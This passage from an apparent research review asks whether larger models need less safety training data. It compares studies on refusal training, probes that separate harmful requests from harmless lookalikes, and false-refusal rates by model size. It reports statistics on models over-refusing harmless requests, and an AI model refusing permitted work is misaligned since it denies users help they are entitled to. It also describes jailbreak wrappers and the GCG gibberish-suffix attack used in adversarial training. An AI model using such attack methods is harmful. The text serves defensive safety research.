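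There are good reasons to doubt that model size explains this result. The team ran each size only once, and when they trained Qwen3 8B with three random seeds in their main experiments, standard DPO's harmful response rate on one of the three test sets had a standard deviation of 10 points. The 8B checkpoint also came from a different maker than the 1.7B and 4B checkpoints. Between those two, standard DPO still got worse by at least five points, going by the published gaps and ranges, but that is a single comparison between models smaller than the smallest Llama 3.

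Other results from the same team varied widely even though model size barely changed. The team trained abliterated versions of three models, all with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using standard DPO on about 7,400 pairs each. The average harmful response rate was 10% for Yi-1.5-9B, 22% for Llama 3 8B and 38% for Qwen3 8B. When the team used the same recipe on the original Qwen3 8B, with its built-in safety training intact, the rate was under 2%.

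They also varied the amount of data for two of these models, using the curriculum each time. The figures below are averages over the three test sets.

| Pairs used (approx.) | Llama 3 8B, harmful responses | Qwen3 8B, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | 12% | 46% |
| 6,600 | 10% | 16% |
| 8,700 | 11% | 4% |

To reach a target of 15%, Llama needed at most 4,400 pairs and Qwen needed more than 6,600. As in Barcelona, Llama leveled off early and Qwen kept improving, but here Qwen ended up safer.

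Both models gave more harmful responses after training on a larger but lower-quality dataset than after training on a smaller, cleaner one. The team built the larger set from BeaverTails, with about 36,000 training pairs. After standard DPO on these pairs, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 72% of the test requests and Qwen3 8B to 59%, compared with 24% and 33% after training on the smaller set. The larger set covers only 4,617 distinct prompts, with about ten pairs for each, and the researchers think many labels remain noisy even after filtering. Llama gave fewer harmful responses than Qwen after training on the smaller set but more after training on the larger one, so the ranking of model families also depends on the data.

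### One thousand examples at five sizes

The widest range of sizes comes from reasoning models. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five models, from 1.5B to 32B parameters, on the same 1,000 safety examples. All five were "distilled" models, meaning that DeepSeek had trained them on answers from its larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to make them reason similarly. To build the safety set, Wang, Tu and colleagues started with about 41,000 harmful requests, had DeepSeek-R1 think through each one given the relevant safety policy, and had GPT-4o score the results. They kept only examples with perfect scores, then thinned those to preserve variety.

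The team measured the share of safe answers across 1,033 test prompts. The table instead shows the share of unsafe answers and the proportion by which training reduced it.

| Model size | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Share of unsafe answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 64.2% | 9.7% | 85% |
| 7B | 54.6% | 6.7% | 88% |
| 8B | 44.3% | 5.4% | 88% |
| 14B | 35.5% | 4.4% | 88% |
| 32B | 31.6% | 3.9% | 88% |

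After training on the same 1,000 safety examples, larger models were safer. But the training removed the same proportion of unsafe answers at every size from 7B to 32B, so the 32B model ended up safer than the 7B model because it was safer to begin with. Only the 1.5B model had a slightly smaller proportional reduction.

On two sets of plainly harmful requests, the 7B and 8B models already gave 98% to 100% safe answers after training, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests used only for testing, was harder. Qwen 1.5B, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B all began with between 50% and 53% safe answers on it, and finished with 84.8%, 87.6% and 92.8%. The gap between the two Qwen models is seven prompts out of 250, and the gap between Qwen 7B and Llama 8B is thirteen.

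Wang and colleagues trained their five models on only one amount of data, 1,000 examples, so their results can't show how quickly each size learned to refuse. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten of those examples made another 7B reasoning model refuse nearly all harmful requests. By 1,000 examples, all five models had probably leveled off, like the two Tulu 3 models.

### A sweep at one size, and one amount at four

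In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. Using 1,000 examples cut attack success substantially more than using 100 did, with a slight rise in false refusals and no loss of reasoning ability. But they tested these amounts only on a 7B model because they lacked the compute for larger ones.

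One study compared model sizes using a fixed training set of 1,000 safety examples plus 100 harmless ones. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and distilled 7B, 8B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1. The test used 50 harmful questions, each asked plainly, through a persuasive rewrite, and through an automated attack that refines its prompt after each refusal. The team wrote the safety examples in six ways, varying how the model reasons before refusing. The best-known way, copying DeepSeek-R1's own safe answers, did poorly because the reasoning often went back and forth on whether to accept a jailbreak's fictional framing. An improved version instructed DeepSeek-R1 to refuse firmly as soon as it recognized a harmful request.

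| Model | Before training | DeepSeek-R1's own answers | Improved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% |
| 8B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |
| 14B | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6.7% |
| 32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |

The figures are attack success rates, averaged over the three kinds of attack. The fairest comparison is between the 7B and 32B models, since both are DeepSeek distillations built on Qwen. The 32B model ended up safer with all six kinds of example, but its advantage was small. With the improved answers, the 7B model's rate was 6.7% and the 32B model's was 3.3%, a difference of five answers out of 150, and the 32B model had started 11 points ahead. How the examples were written made a much larger difference. A 7B model trained on the improved answers was far safer than a 32B model trained on the originals.

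In the crudest version of the safety examples, every harmful request received the same one-line refusal with no reasoning. The 7B model's attack success rate stayed at 63.3% after training on these examples. The 32B model's rate fell by about half, to 26.7%, but its average score on math and coding tests also dropped, from 73.5% to 54.4%. Larger models may be able to generalize from examples that contain too little information for smaller ones. However, the 14B model's rate was only 1.3% with the same examples, far lower than the 32B model's, so something other than size also mattered.

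### Base models with no safety training

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), the oldest of these experiments, fine-tuned the pretrained base versions of Meta's original LLaMA 7B and 13B and of Falcon 7B. It added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. Each model size trained on the same mixes, so the number and share of safety examples were equal across sizes, which makes this the cleanest comparison to start with.

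On LLaMA 7B, harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the mix) were enough to reduce it substantially. With 2,000, or about 9%, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 borderline prompts. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B followed similar patterns. Bianchi and colleagues say they don't know whether larger models need the same number of examples to bring harmfulness below a given threshold. Going from 7B to 13B less than doubles the number of parameters, so a difference that is modest between 8B and 70B could easily go undetected.

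The five experiments compare as follows.

| Study | Sizes | Safety examples per model | What happened as size increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, 13B | 100 to 2,000, with 20,000 general examples | Similar patterns at both sizes |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B; Qwen 2.5 7B, 72B | Up to between 2,153 and 6,410 DPO pairs | Safer at the start; Qwen 72B leveled off sooner than Qwen 7B; Llama 70B over-refused sooner than Llama 8B |
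| Wang and colleagues | Distilled 1.5B, 7B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1,000 | Safer before and after; same proportional gain from 7B up |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distilled 7B, 8B, 32B; Qwen3 14B | 1,000, with 100 harmless examples; 100 to 2,000 at 7B only | 32B slightly safer than 7B with every kind of example |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | About 8,700 DPO pairs | Less safe with standard DPO; about equally safe with a curriculum |

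Only Bianchi and colleagues and the Barcelona team tested different amounts of safety data on more than one model size within a family. Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA models were too close in size to reveal much, and the Barcelona team changed the settings and the data along with the size. Larger models seem to need fewer additional examples when they start out safer. The evidence that they learn more from each example comes mainly from the Qwen 2.5 pair.

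### Why finished models can't settle it

Comparing models that developers have already released is much cheaper than training new ones, but it doesn't show whether larger models need less safety data. A released model's violation rate depends on how much safety data its developer used, and the developer may have chosen that amount with the violation rate in mind. So even if Llama 70B resists attacks better than Llama 8B, it may not have needed less safety data. Suppose a team adds safety data to each size until 5% of adversarial prompts succeed. The finished models will look equally safe even if the small one needed three times as much data. If the team instead uses the same large set of safety data for every size, all the models may level off at similar violation rates, as Ai2's did.

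Published comparisons of finished models don't agree. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench, which tests models against a range of automated attacks, and found no link between size and robustness within model families. A year later, the Barcelona team studied two newer families and found the larger models clearly safer before it trained them. Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary chat models of the sizes they trained. Size made little difference there, with the 1.5B, 7B, 8B and 14B models giving safe answers 81.6%, 80.7%, 85.0% and 86.5% of the time, respectively. Among the distilled models of the same four sizes, the share of safe answers before safety training rose from 35.8% to 64.5%. How much safer larger models start out therefore depends on what the developers did and not on size alone.

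HarmBench found no link between model size and robustness, which is consistent with Meta's result. That finding would be expected if developers already adjust their data mixes by size, as Meta did, but also if size made no difference to how much safety data a model needs.

### When the judge misreads small models

Comparisons across model sizes also assume that the judge treats every size alike. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) gives reasons to question this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models of 1B and 8B parameters and Qwen3 models of 4B and 8B on harmless data, then used two automated judges to score the models' answers to 1,840 harmful prompts. Llama Guard decided whether each answer was unsafe, and the second judge decided whether the model had complied with the request.

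The two judges' scores agreed more closely as models got larger. For the 1B model, the scores often moved in opposite directions during training, with Llama Guard detecting fewer harmful answers while the other judge detected more compliance. The researchers speculate that small models write less coherent answers, which are harder for the judges to score accurately, but they did not test this.

They have firmer evidence that Llama Guard can misclassify incoherent answers as unsafe. After they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, the model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe, even though a single letter gives no harmful help. The problem also affected the larger 8B model. Fine-tuning on the same questions raised the measured rate of harmful answers from 27% to 49% for the 4B model and from 7% to 36%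 for the 8B model.

If small models do tend to write less coherent answers, a study that relies on Llama Guard could make them look less safe than they are and exaggerate the benefit of size. Garcia-Gasulla et al., Wang et al. and Zhang et al. all relied on it. The 1.5B model in the STAR-1 experiment is the most likely to have been misjudged this way, and some of the extra answers counted as unsafe may only have been garbled.

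Other judges could instead bias the results toward small models. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human labels on 186 of 200 answers. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had called a harmful answer safe. If it misses harm more often in clumsy answers than in fluent ones, it would make small models look safer, which might explain some of the 1.7B model's advantage under standard DPO. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of a model's answers alongside its safety, and they do so with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model. High perplexity in answers from the smaller models would be a reason to have people read the answers before concluding that larger models learn faster.

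## Do larger models need fewer labels to tell harmful requests from harmless lookalikes?

The Llama 3 team explained its finding by proposing that larger models are better at telling adversarial context from borderline context. Fine-tuning experiments test this only indirectly, because a model that refuses a harmless request may still be able to tell it from a harmful one. Researchers can measure that ability separately by training a small classifier on the model's internal state. By that measure, larger models need fewer labeled examples, often several times fewer. After safety training, though, larger models have often refused more harmless requests than smaller models have.

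### Reading harm from inside a model

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from these activations. Training the probe does not change the language model. If a simple probe predicts well after training on a few labeled examples, the activations must already separate the two classes fairly cleanly.

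*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) examines how a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the model it reads and the number of labels it trains on. The study covers 20 models from five families, with 0.5B to 72B parameters, and ten training set sizes from 32 to 1 million labels. All 20 are base models, so no earlier safety training affects the comparison.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Wu and Wei use the error, E = 1 − AUROC, so lower is better. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change with how cautious the classifier is. A low error means that a good trade-off between violations and false refusals is available, whatever threshold the developer chooses.

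Public safety datasets were too easy for this experiment. On 14 of them, a classifier that used only which words each example contained, without a language model, reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets out of minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. One harmful request in the "general harm" dataset reads "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless version asks about stage money. The jailbreak dataset puts both examples in a pair inside the same wrapper, such as a role-play persona, so that the wrapper doesn't reveal the label. The other datasets cover true and false statements, an assistant agreeing with a user's false claim, violations of a content policy, and requests hidden in documents that an AI agent reads.

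The pairs resemble the borderline examples that developers add to safety data, except that here every harmful example has a harmless lookalike.

### Deriving the two laws

Wu and Wei derived their formulas on the truth dataset, using the seven Qwen2.5 models and a probe named CC++ that reads every layer at every token. With 1 million labels, the probe's error fell from 0.18 on the 0.5B model to 0.056 on the 72B model. Plotted with both axes on a log scale, the seven errors lie close to a straight line, which means that they follow a power law:

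E(N) = A · N^(−α)

In the fitted formula E(N) = A·N^(−α), N is the model size in billions of parameters, A is the predicted error at 1B, and α sets how steeply the error falls as models grow. The fit gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. Wu and Wei treat E(N) as a floor, the error that a probe approaches as it gets more labels.

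The other law describes how quickly the probe gets there. With no labels it can only guess, so its error starts at 0.5 and has a distance of 0.5 − E(N) to cover. Wu and Wei compared six common learning curves and chose a simple one in which D labels cover a fraction D/(D + D0) of that distance. D0 is the halfway point, since setting D = D0 gives one half. The fraction still to cover is D0/(D + D0), so

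E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · D0/(D + D0)

They then fitted D0 separately for each model. It fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B. On log scales the slope against model size was −0.51, with a standard error of 0.15. That is close to −1/2, so they set D0 = B/√N, with one constant B for the whole family. Substituting this and multiplying top and bottom by √N gives the final form:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

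For truth judgement on Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400.

### What the laws imply at 8B and 70B

At 8B, the floor is 0.15 × 8^(−0.22), or about 0.095, and the halfway point is 3,400/√8, or about 1,200 labels. At 70B, the floor is about 0.059 and the halfway point about 410 labels. If both models get 1,200 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.30 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 70B model.

The table adds the number of labels that the formula gives for two fixed targets.

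| Truth judgement, Qwen2.5 constants | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Error floor | 0.095 | 0.059 |
| Labels to get halfway to the floor | 1,200 | 410 |
| Labels to reach an error of 0.15 | 7,600 | 1,600 |
| Labels to reach an error of 0.08 | Out of reach | 8,100 |

The larger model needs about a third as many labels to get halfway to its own floor. To reach a fixed target of 0.15, it needs about a fifth as many, because its floor is further below that target. The 8B model can't reach a target of 0.08 with any amount of data.

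On these probes, larger models have a smaller D0, which means they learn faster, and a lower floor, which means they reach a better trade-off.

The formula smooths over a lot of variation, however. Here are the separately fitted halfway points next to the ones that B/√N gives.

| Qwen2.5 model | Fitted halfway point | From B/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,200 | 4,900 |
| 1.5B | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| 3B | 980 | 1,900 |
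| 7B | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| 14B | 850 | 880 |
| 32B | 1,400 | 590 |
| 72B | 240 | 400 |

The 7B model needed twice as many labels as the 3B model, and the 32B model needed more than the 14B model. Between 7B and 72B, the fitted halfway point fell by a factor of nine, while the formula predicts a factor of three. The trend is clear across the whole range, but predictions for a single step, such as 8B to 70B, could be far off.

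Model family made more difference than that step. At 8B, the halfway point is about 1,200 labels for Qwen2.5, 1,000 for OLMo-3, 510 for Ministral-3, 440 for Gemma-4 and 140 for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 needed less than an eighth as many labels as the older Qwen2.5. The benefit of size also varied between families. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent on N separately for each family instead of fixing it at one half, it ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. Going from 8B to 70B would cut the number of labels needed by about a fifth with the smaller exponent and three quarters with the larger. The low figure is uncertain because the Ministral-3 models only span 3B to 14B.

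Pretraining matters as well as size. On truth judgement, the error of a simpler probe on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 at 10,000 steps into pretraining to 0.105 by the end of the second pretraining stage. The apparent advantage of larger models may therefore come partly from longer or better pretraining.

Even so, the laws predict error reasonably well within a family. Wu and Wei fitted them on a family's smaller models and predicted the error for the next size up. With enough labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. They tested no dense model above 72B. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token, so their size is harder to define. The two from a tested family had errors typical of a dense model with somewhat fewer parameters than their total.

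### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

The constants for harmful requests matter more here than those for truth judgement, which isn't a safety task. The table gives the constants for CC++ on Qwen2.5, with the floors and halfway points calculated from them.

| Task | A | α | B | Floor at 8B | Floor at 70B | Halfway at 8B | Halfway at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3,400 | 0.095 | 0.059 | 1,200 | 410 |
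| General harm | 0.054 | 0.41 | 112 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 40 | 13 |
| Jailbreak | 0.17 | 0.21 | 2,135 | 0.11 | 0.071 | 750 | 260 |

Models of both sizes need very few labels to tell plainly worded harmful requests from their harmless lookalikes. Wrapping the requests in a jailbreak makes them much harder to tell apart, and the 8B model's floor rises from 0.023 to 0.11.

The halfway figures for general harm are misleading, though. The 70B figure of 13 labels is below the smallest amount Wu and Wei tested, and the formula fits this task loosely. It predicts that the 7B model reaches an error of 0.05 with about 700 labels, but the model needed 19,000. The measured error falls quickly at first and then very slowly. Adding one more constant to the formula to make its curve more gradual cuts the typical deviation from 0.040 to 0.012.

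The measured label counts are a better guide for these two tasks.

| Task and target error | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm, 0.10 | 920 | 460 | 350 | 120 |
| General harm, 0.05 | 19,000 | 5,500 | 2,300 | 790 |
| Jailbreak, 0.15 | 61,000 | 12,000 | 4,200 | 1,400 |
| Jailbreak, 0.10 | Not reached with 1 million | 96,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |

The 72B model needed about an eighth as many labels as the 7B model for the easier harm target, about one twenty-fourth as many for the stricter one, and about one forty-fourth as many for the easier jailbreak target. These savings are much larger than the factor of three that the square root suggests. They are good evidence for the first half of the Llama 3 team's explanation, that larger models distinguish more clearly, internally, between harmful and harmless requests.

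### Why a readable distinction may not change refusals

The laws describe how many labels a separate classifier needs to tell harmful requests from harmless lookalikes, not how many examples will teach the language model to refuse. Fine-tuning changes the model's activations as well as its outputs, and the model has to learn to write a good answer as well as to classify the request. The 410 labels at 70B are therefore not an estimate of how many refusal examples a model of that size needs.

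Half of the probe's labeled examples are harmless lookalikes, so the probe can't succeed by treating alarming words as a sign of harm. A model fine-tuned only on harmful requests can use that shortcut, whatever its size. Safety data can easily allow it, as the public datasets that a word-counting classifier could solve did.

The developer's later training doesn't seem to destroy the distinction either. Wu and Wei probed the chat versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models on truth judgement and found errors 0.60 to 0.87 times those of the base models. If the same holds for harm, which they didn't test on chat models, a chat model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process probably has the information it needs to recognize that the request is harmless.

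### False refusals by size after the same training

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, provide the widest comparison of model behavior. They fine-tuned 15 base models, from 2B to 70B parameters, on 2,000 examples each, of which 200 (10%) were harmful requests paired with refusals. In the plain version, the answer was a standard refusal. In the second, GPT-4 wrote a short reason before the refusal, to teach the model to consider a sensitive request before answering it. In the third, each base model wrote its own reasons, which generally helped less than GPT-4's.

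The team measured false refusals on XSTest-Safe, the harmless part of XSTest, and on OR-Bench-Hard, the hardest prompts from OR-Bench. It searched the answers for refusal phrases and had people review them. The table shows false refusal rates for the plain refusals and the GPT-4 reasons, computed here as 100% minus the published compliance rates.

| Model | XSTest-Safe, plain | XSTest-Safe, reasons | OR-Bench-Hard, plain | OR-Bench-Hard, reasons |
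|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 8% | 26% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 3% | 47% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36% | 4% | 54% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 8% | 57% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 28% | 12% | 67% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 8% | 47% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 14% | 71% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11% | 9% | 29% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 10% | 36% | 28% |
| Falcon 7B | 31% | 5% | 39% | 18% |
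| Falcon 40B | 28% | 7% | 75% | 49% |

Si and colleagues conclude that larger models in the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families benefit more from written reasons, which they attribute to stronger reasoning. On XSTest-Safe, the reasons cut false refusals by 32 percentage points in Llama 2 70B and 18 in Llama 2 7B. In Gemma 2, the reductions were five points at 9B and two at 2B. Part of this advantage comes from the larger models refusing more to begin with. Llama 2 70B ended up with fewer false refusals on this test than Llama 2 7B, but Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B ended up with more than their 8B versions.

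The results on OR-Bench-Hard are more consistent and go against the Llama 3 team's explanation. With plain refusals, the largest model refused more harmless prompts than the smallest in all seven families tested, including the first generations of Llama and Gemma. The same was true with GPT-4's reasons, although the gap in Gemma 2 shrank to one point.

A possible reason is that 200 examples teach refusal more thoroughly to a large model than to a small one. That would fit the Egida experiments, in which Llama 70B began to over-refuse before Llama 8B did. If so, using less safety data at 70B, as Meta did, could help prevent over-refusal. Because Si and colleagues kept the number of safety examples at 200, their results can't show whether 70B models would have done better with 50.

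The violation rates complicate this for one family, Gemma 2. With GPT-4's reasons, the 2B model complied with 20% of the harmful prompts in XSTest and 11% in MaliciousInstruct, compared with 5% and 3% for the 9B model. The two models' false refusal rates were within a percentage point of each other on both tests, so the larger model had the better trade-off. Llama Guard scored the answers to harmful prompts and may misjudge clumsy ones from a 2B model, but such errors are unlikely to explain the 15-point gap on XSTest. The Llama models had violation rates of at most 7% at every size, which left little room for larger models to show a similar advantage.

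A larger model also benefited more in an experiment that used only prompts. Si and colleagues asked released chat models to explain each request before answering it. On XSTest-Safe, this cut false refusals from 48% to 32% in the 7B version of the first Gemma generation, but only from 52% to 46% in the 2B version. Both complied with at most 2% of harmful requests. The 7B model's larger improvement is what the Llama 3 team's explanation would predict.

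### How stock refusals hide what a model can tell apart

The form of the refusals in the training data may determine whether a model uses the distinction between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each safety answer into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows it. They then fine-tuned base models on the statement alone, the reason alone, or both, using the same requests each time. They trained each model on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones, so safety examples made up 20% of the data.

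Llama 3.1 8B's false refusal rate on two sets of harmless lookalikes was 54% after training on the statement alone, 60% on the statement and the reason, and 35% on the reason alone. In all three cases, the model complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests on either test. The starting model and the 256 training requests were the same each time, so the 25-point gap between the highest and lowest rates came from the training answers.

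Kim and Kim think that stock openings tie refusals to superficial cues. To check, they measured which words in a prompt most influenced the model's output on a sample from XSTest-Safe. After training on reasons alone, the influential words were meaningful to the request in 99% of cases. After training on statements and reasons, they were meaningful in only 9% of cases, and in 61% they were risky-sounding words such as "kill". A neutral opening caused almost as many false refusals as a refusal did. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", the false refusal rate was still 55%, which suggests that repetition is itself a problem.

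In another test, they added the stock refusal only to training answers where the request contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "steal", compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 64% to 52%, but compliance with harmless prompts containing "drug", "kill" or "shoot" didn't fall. The model had learned a rule about a word, which it could follow without working out what the request meant.

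The next table gives the false refusal rate for each of the three kinds of answer at different model sizes, on the two sets of harmless prompts combined.

| Model | Statement only | Statement and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% | 51% | 24% |

When the training answers contained only reasons, the larger model in every family except Gemma 2 refused harmless requests six or seven percentage points less often. The Gemma 2 2B and 9B models were about level, at 31% and 32%. With only stock statements, Llama 70B refused more than Llama 8B, which matches the pattern in Si and colleagues' plain version, but the larger Qwen model refused less than the smaller one. With both a statement and a reason, the two Llama models complied with 2% of the harmful requests on each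 safety test, and the 70B model's false refusal rate was 12 points lower. This is the better trade-off at the same violation rate that the Llama 3 team described.

Rewording the reasons in the training examples reduced false refusals more than a ninefold increase in model size did. Llama 3.1 8B refused 25% of harmless requests after training on reasons that named the requested action, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", compared with 29% for Llama 3.1 70B trained on ordinary reasons.

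Kim and Kim's result for the statement-and-reason version conflicts with Si and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 70B over-refuses more than 8B even with written reasons. The two studies used different safety examples in different proportions and put the reason in different places. Kim and Kim also counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as refusals, and used another language model as the judge. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

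### Do larger models just learn everything from fewer examples?

Larger models might need less safety data simply because they need less fine-tuning data of any kind. Wu and Wei describe two earlier laws that point this way. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024), Biao Zhang and colleagues fit the loss after fine-tuning as a floor plus a product of two power laws, one in the amount of data and one in a factor such as model size:

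loss = floor + C · N^(−a) · D^(−b)

If we hold the loss fixed and solve for D, the data needed is proportional to N^(−a/b). If the exponents a and b are both positive, a larger model needs fewer examples whatever the task is.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the value of pretraining as the extra data a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the fine-tuned one. When models moved from English text to Python code, this amount grew with model size to the power 0.38, so it would be about 2.3 times larger at 70B than at 8B. This ratio doesn't directly measure how many fewer examples the 70B model needs, because each model is compared with a from-scratch model of its own size. Both laws give larger models an advantage, but neither involves refusals or harm.

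The probes also don't show anything special about harm. Wu and Wei fitted a separate exponent on model size for each Qwen2.5 task, and the table gives the factor by which each exponent implies the halfway point would fall as model size grows from 8B to 70B.

| Task | Exponent on model size | Fewer labels at 70B than at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.51 | 3.0 times |
| Jailbreak | 0.40 | 2.4 times |
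| Prompt injection | 0.33 | 2.0 times |
| General harm | 0.32 | 2.0 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.28 | 1.8 times |
| Policy violation | 0.12 | 1.3 times |

The largest reduction in labels is on telling true statements from false ones, which is not a safety task. Similarly, Anthropic's larger preference models in 2022 did better on helpfulness comparisons as well as harmlessness comparisons.

Faster learning in general doesn't by itself explain why a larger model would need a smaller *share* of safety data. Suppose an 8B model needs 10,000 safety examples and 90,000 helpfulness examples, and a 70B model needs a third of each. The 70B mix then has about 3,300 safety examples and 30,000 helpfulness examples, so the safety share is still 10%. If the developer keeps all 90,000 helpfulness examples, the share falls to about 3.6%. Developers have good reason to keep them, because more helpfulness data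 may keep improving a large model after its refusals have leveled off. The Llama 3 paper doesn't give the number of examples in each mix, so Meta's finding could have come about this way.

False refusals help separate the two explanations. On OR-Bench-Hard, the larger Llama and Falcon models refused more harmless prompts after the same training, roughly as if they had learned faster. Gemma 2 9B and Kim and Kim's Llama 3.1 70B seemed better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, since they reached better trade-offs than the smaller models in their families.

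The two fine-tuning studies, by Si and colleagues and by Kim and Kim, trained on harmful requests without harmless lookalikes, which may explain why the larger models so often did worse. Meta's safety data, by contrast, included borderline examples, and half of Wu and Wei's probe labels were lookalikes. A larger model may need lookalikes in its training data before its clearer internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests affects what it refuses. If so, the 70B models could over-refuse in Si and colleagues' experiment and still be easier to balance in Meta's.

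## How do the examples and the compute needed scale with model size?

Meta's finding is about the share of safety data, but a developer planning a larger model would rather have a formula for the amount needed at any size. Fitting one requires training models of many sizes until each meets the same target. Canale looked for such a study in 2026 and found none, so he used two substitutes, another team's data on text classifiers and small training runs of his own. In both, larger models usually needed fewer training examples but rarely needed less compute, because training on each example takes more compute in a larger model. Neither experiment trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests.

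### How adversarial training works

The classifier data come from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which turned language models into classifiers and measured how easily an attacker could fool them. In the spam task, for example, the attacker adds ten tokens of gibberish to the end of an email and succeeds if the classifier now gives the wrong label. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only emails that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, so errors it already made don't raise the rate.

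Classifiers make it easier to compare model sizes than chat models do, because nobody has to judge free text and even very small models handle most of the tasks well. The team mainly used Pythia, a set of ten research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion or so tokens. They replaced each model's output layer with a two-way classifier, which left 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They repeated part of the work on Qwen2.5 models. The six tasks included spam, film reviews, matching passwords and a "harmless" task, in which the classifier reads two conversations and picks the one where the assistant behaved less harmfully.

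The most important attack here is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to find token swaps that push the model toward the wrong label. It keeps the best swap and repeats, so more iterations make the attack stronger.

Adversarial training uses such attacks to produce training examples. Each round has four steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the classifier in its current state.
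2. Add the attacked versions, with their correct labels, to a growing pool.
3. Train the classifier on 1,000 examples, at most 800 from the pool and the rest unattacked.
4. Save a copy for testing and start the next round.

The attack increases from 8 to 64 GCG iterations during training because a partly trained classifier soon resists the weaker version. The unattacked examples serve a similar purpose to borderline prompts in safety data. Accuracy on unattacked text usually held steady or improved.

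### Fewer rounds, but more compute

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7B-parameter model than against a 124M-parameter one. On a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

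Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate (ASR) from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. In both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach a given ASR. Howe and colleagues therefore call larger models more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient.

Some of that sample efficiency comes from a better starting point. Large and small models improved at similar rates, and large models that started ahead kept their lead but did not widen it. The distilled reasoning models in the STAR-1 experiment showed the same pattern from 7B to 32B.

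Howe and colleagues did find one advantage of larger models that looks more like better generalization. They trained classifiers on gibberish at the end of a prompt, then tested them with gibberish inserted 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their resistance, while some smaller ones stopped improving. No size resisted attacks reliably when the gibberish came at the start. But when the classifiers were trained on random tokens instead of GCG, small models gained more resistance to GCG than large ones did. Howe and colleagues suspect that a simple lesson about odd endings helps small models but adds little for large ones.

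They also found that when a defender doubles the compute used for adversarial training, the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate less than doubles. This was true at every model size they studied, so an attacker who also doubles their compute can succeed more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the team suggests that it could eventually disappear if the trend continues. The amount of training a developer needs to hold the attack success rate at a fixed level therefore also depends on how much compute attackers use.

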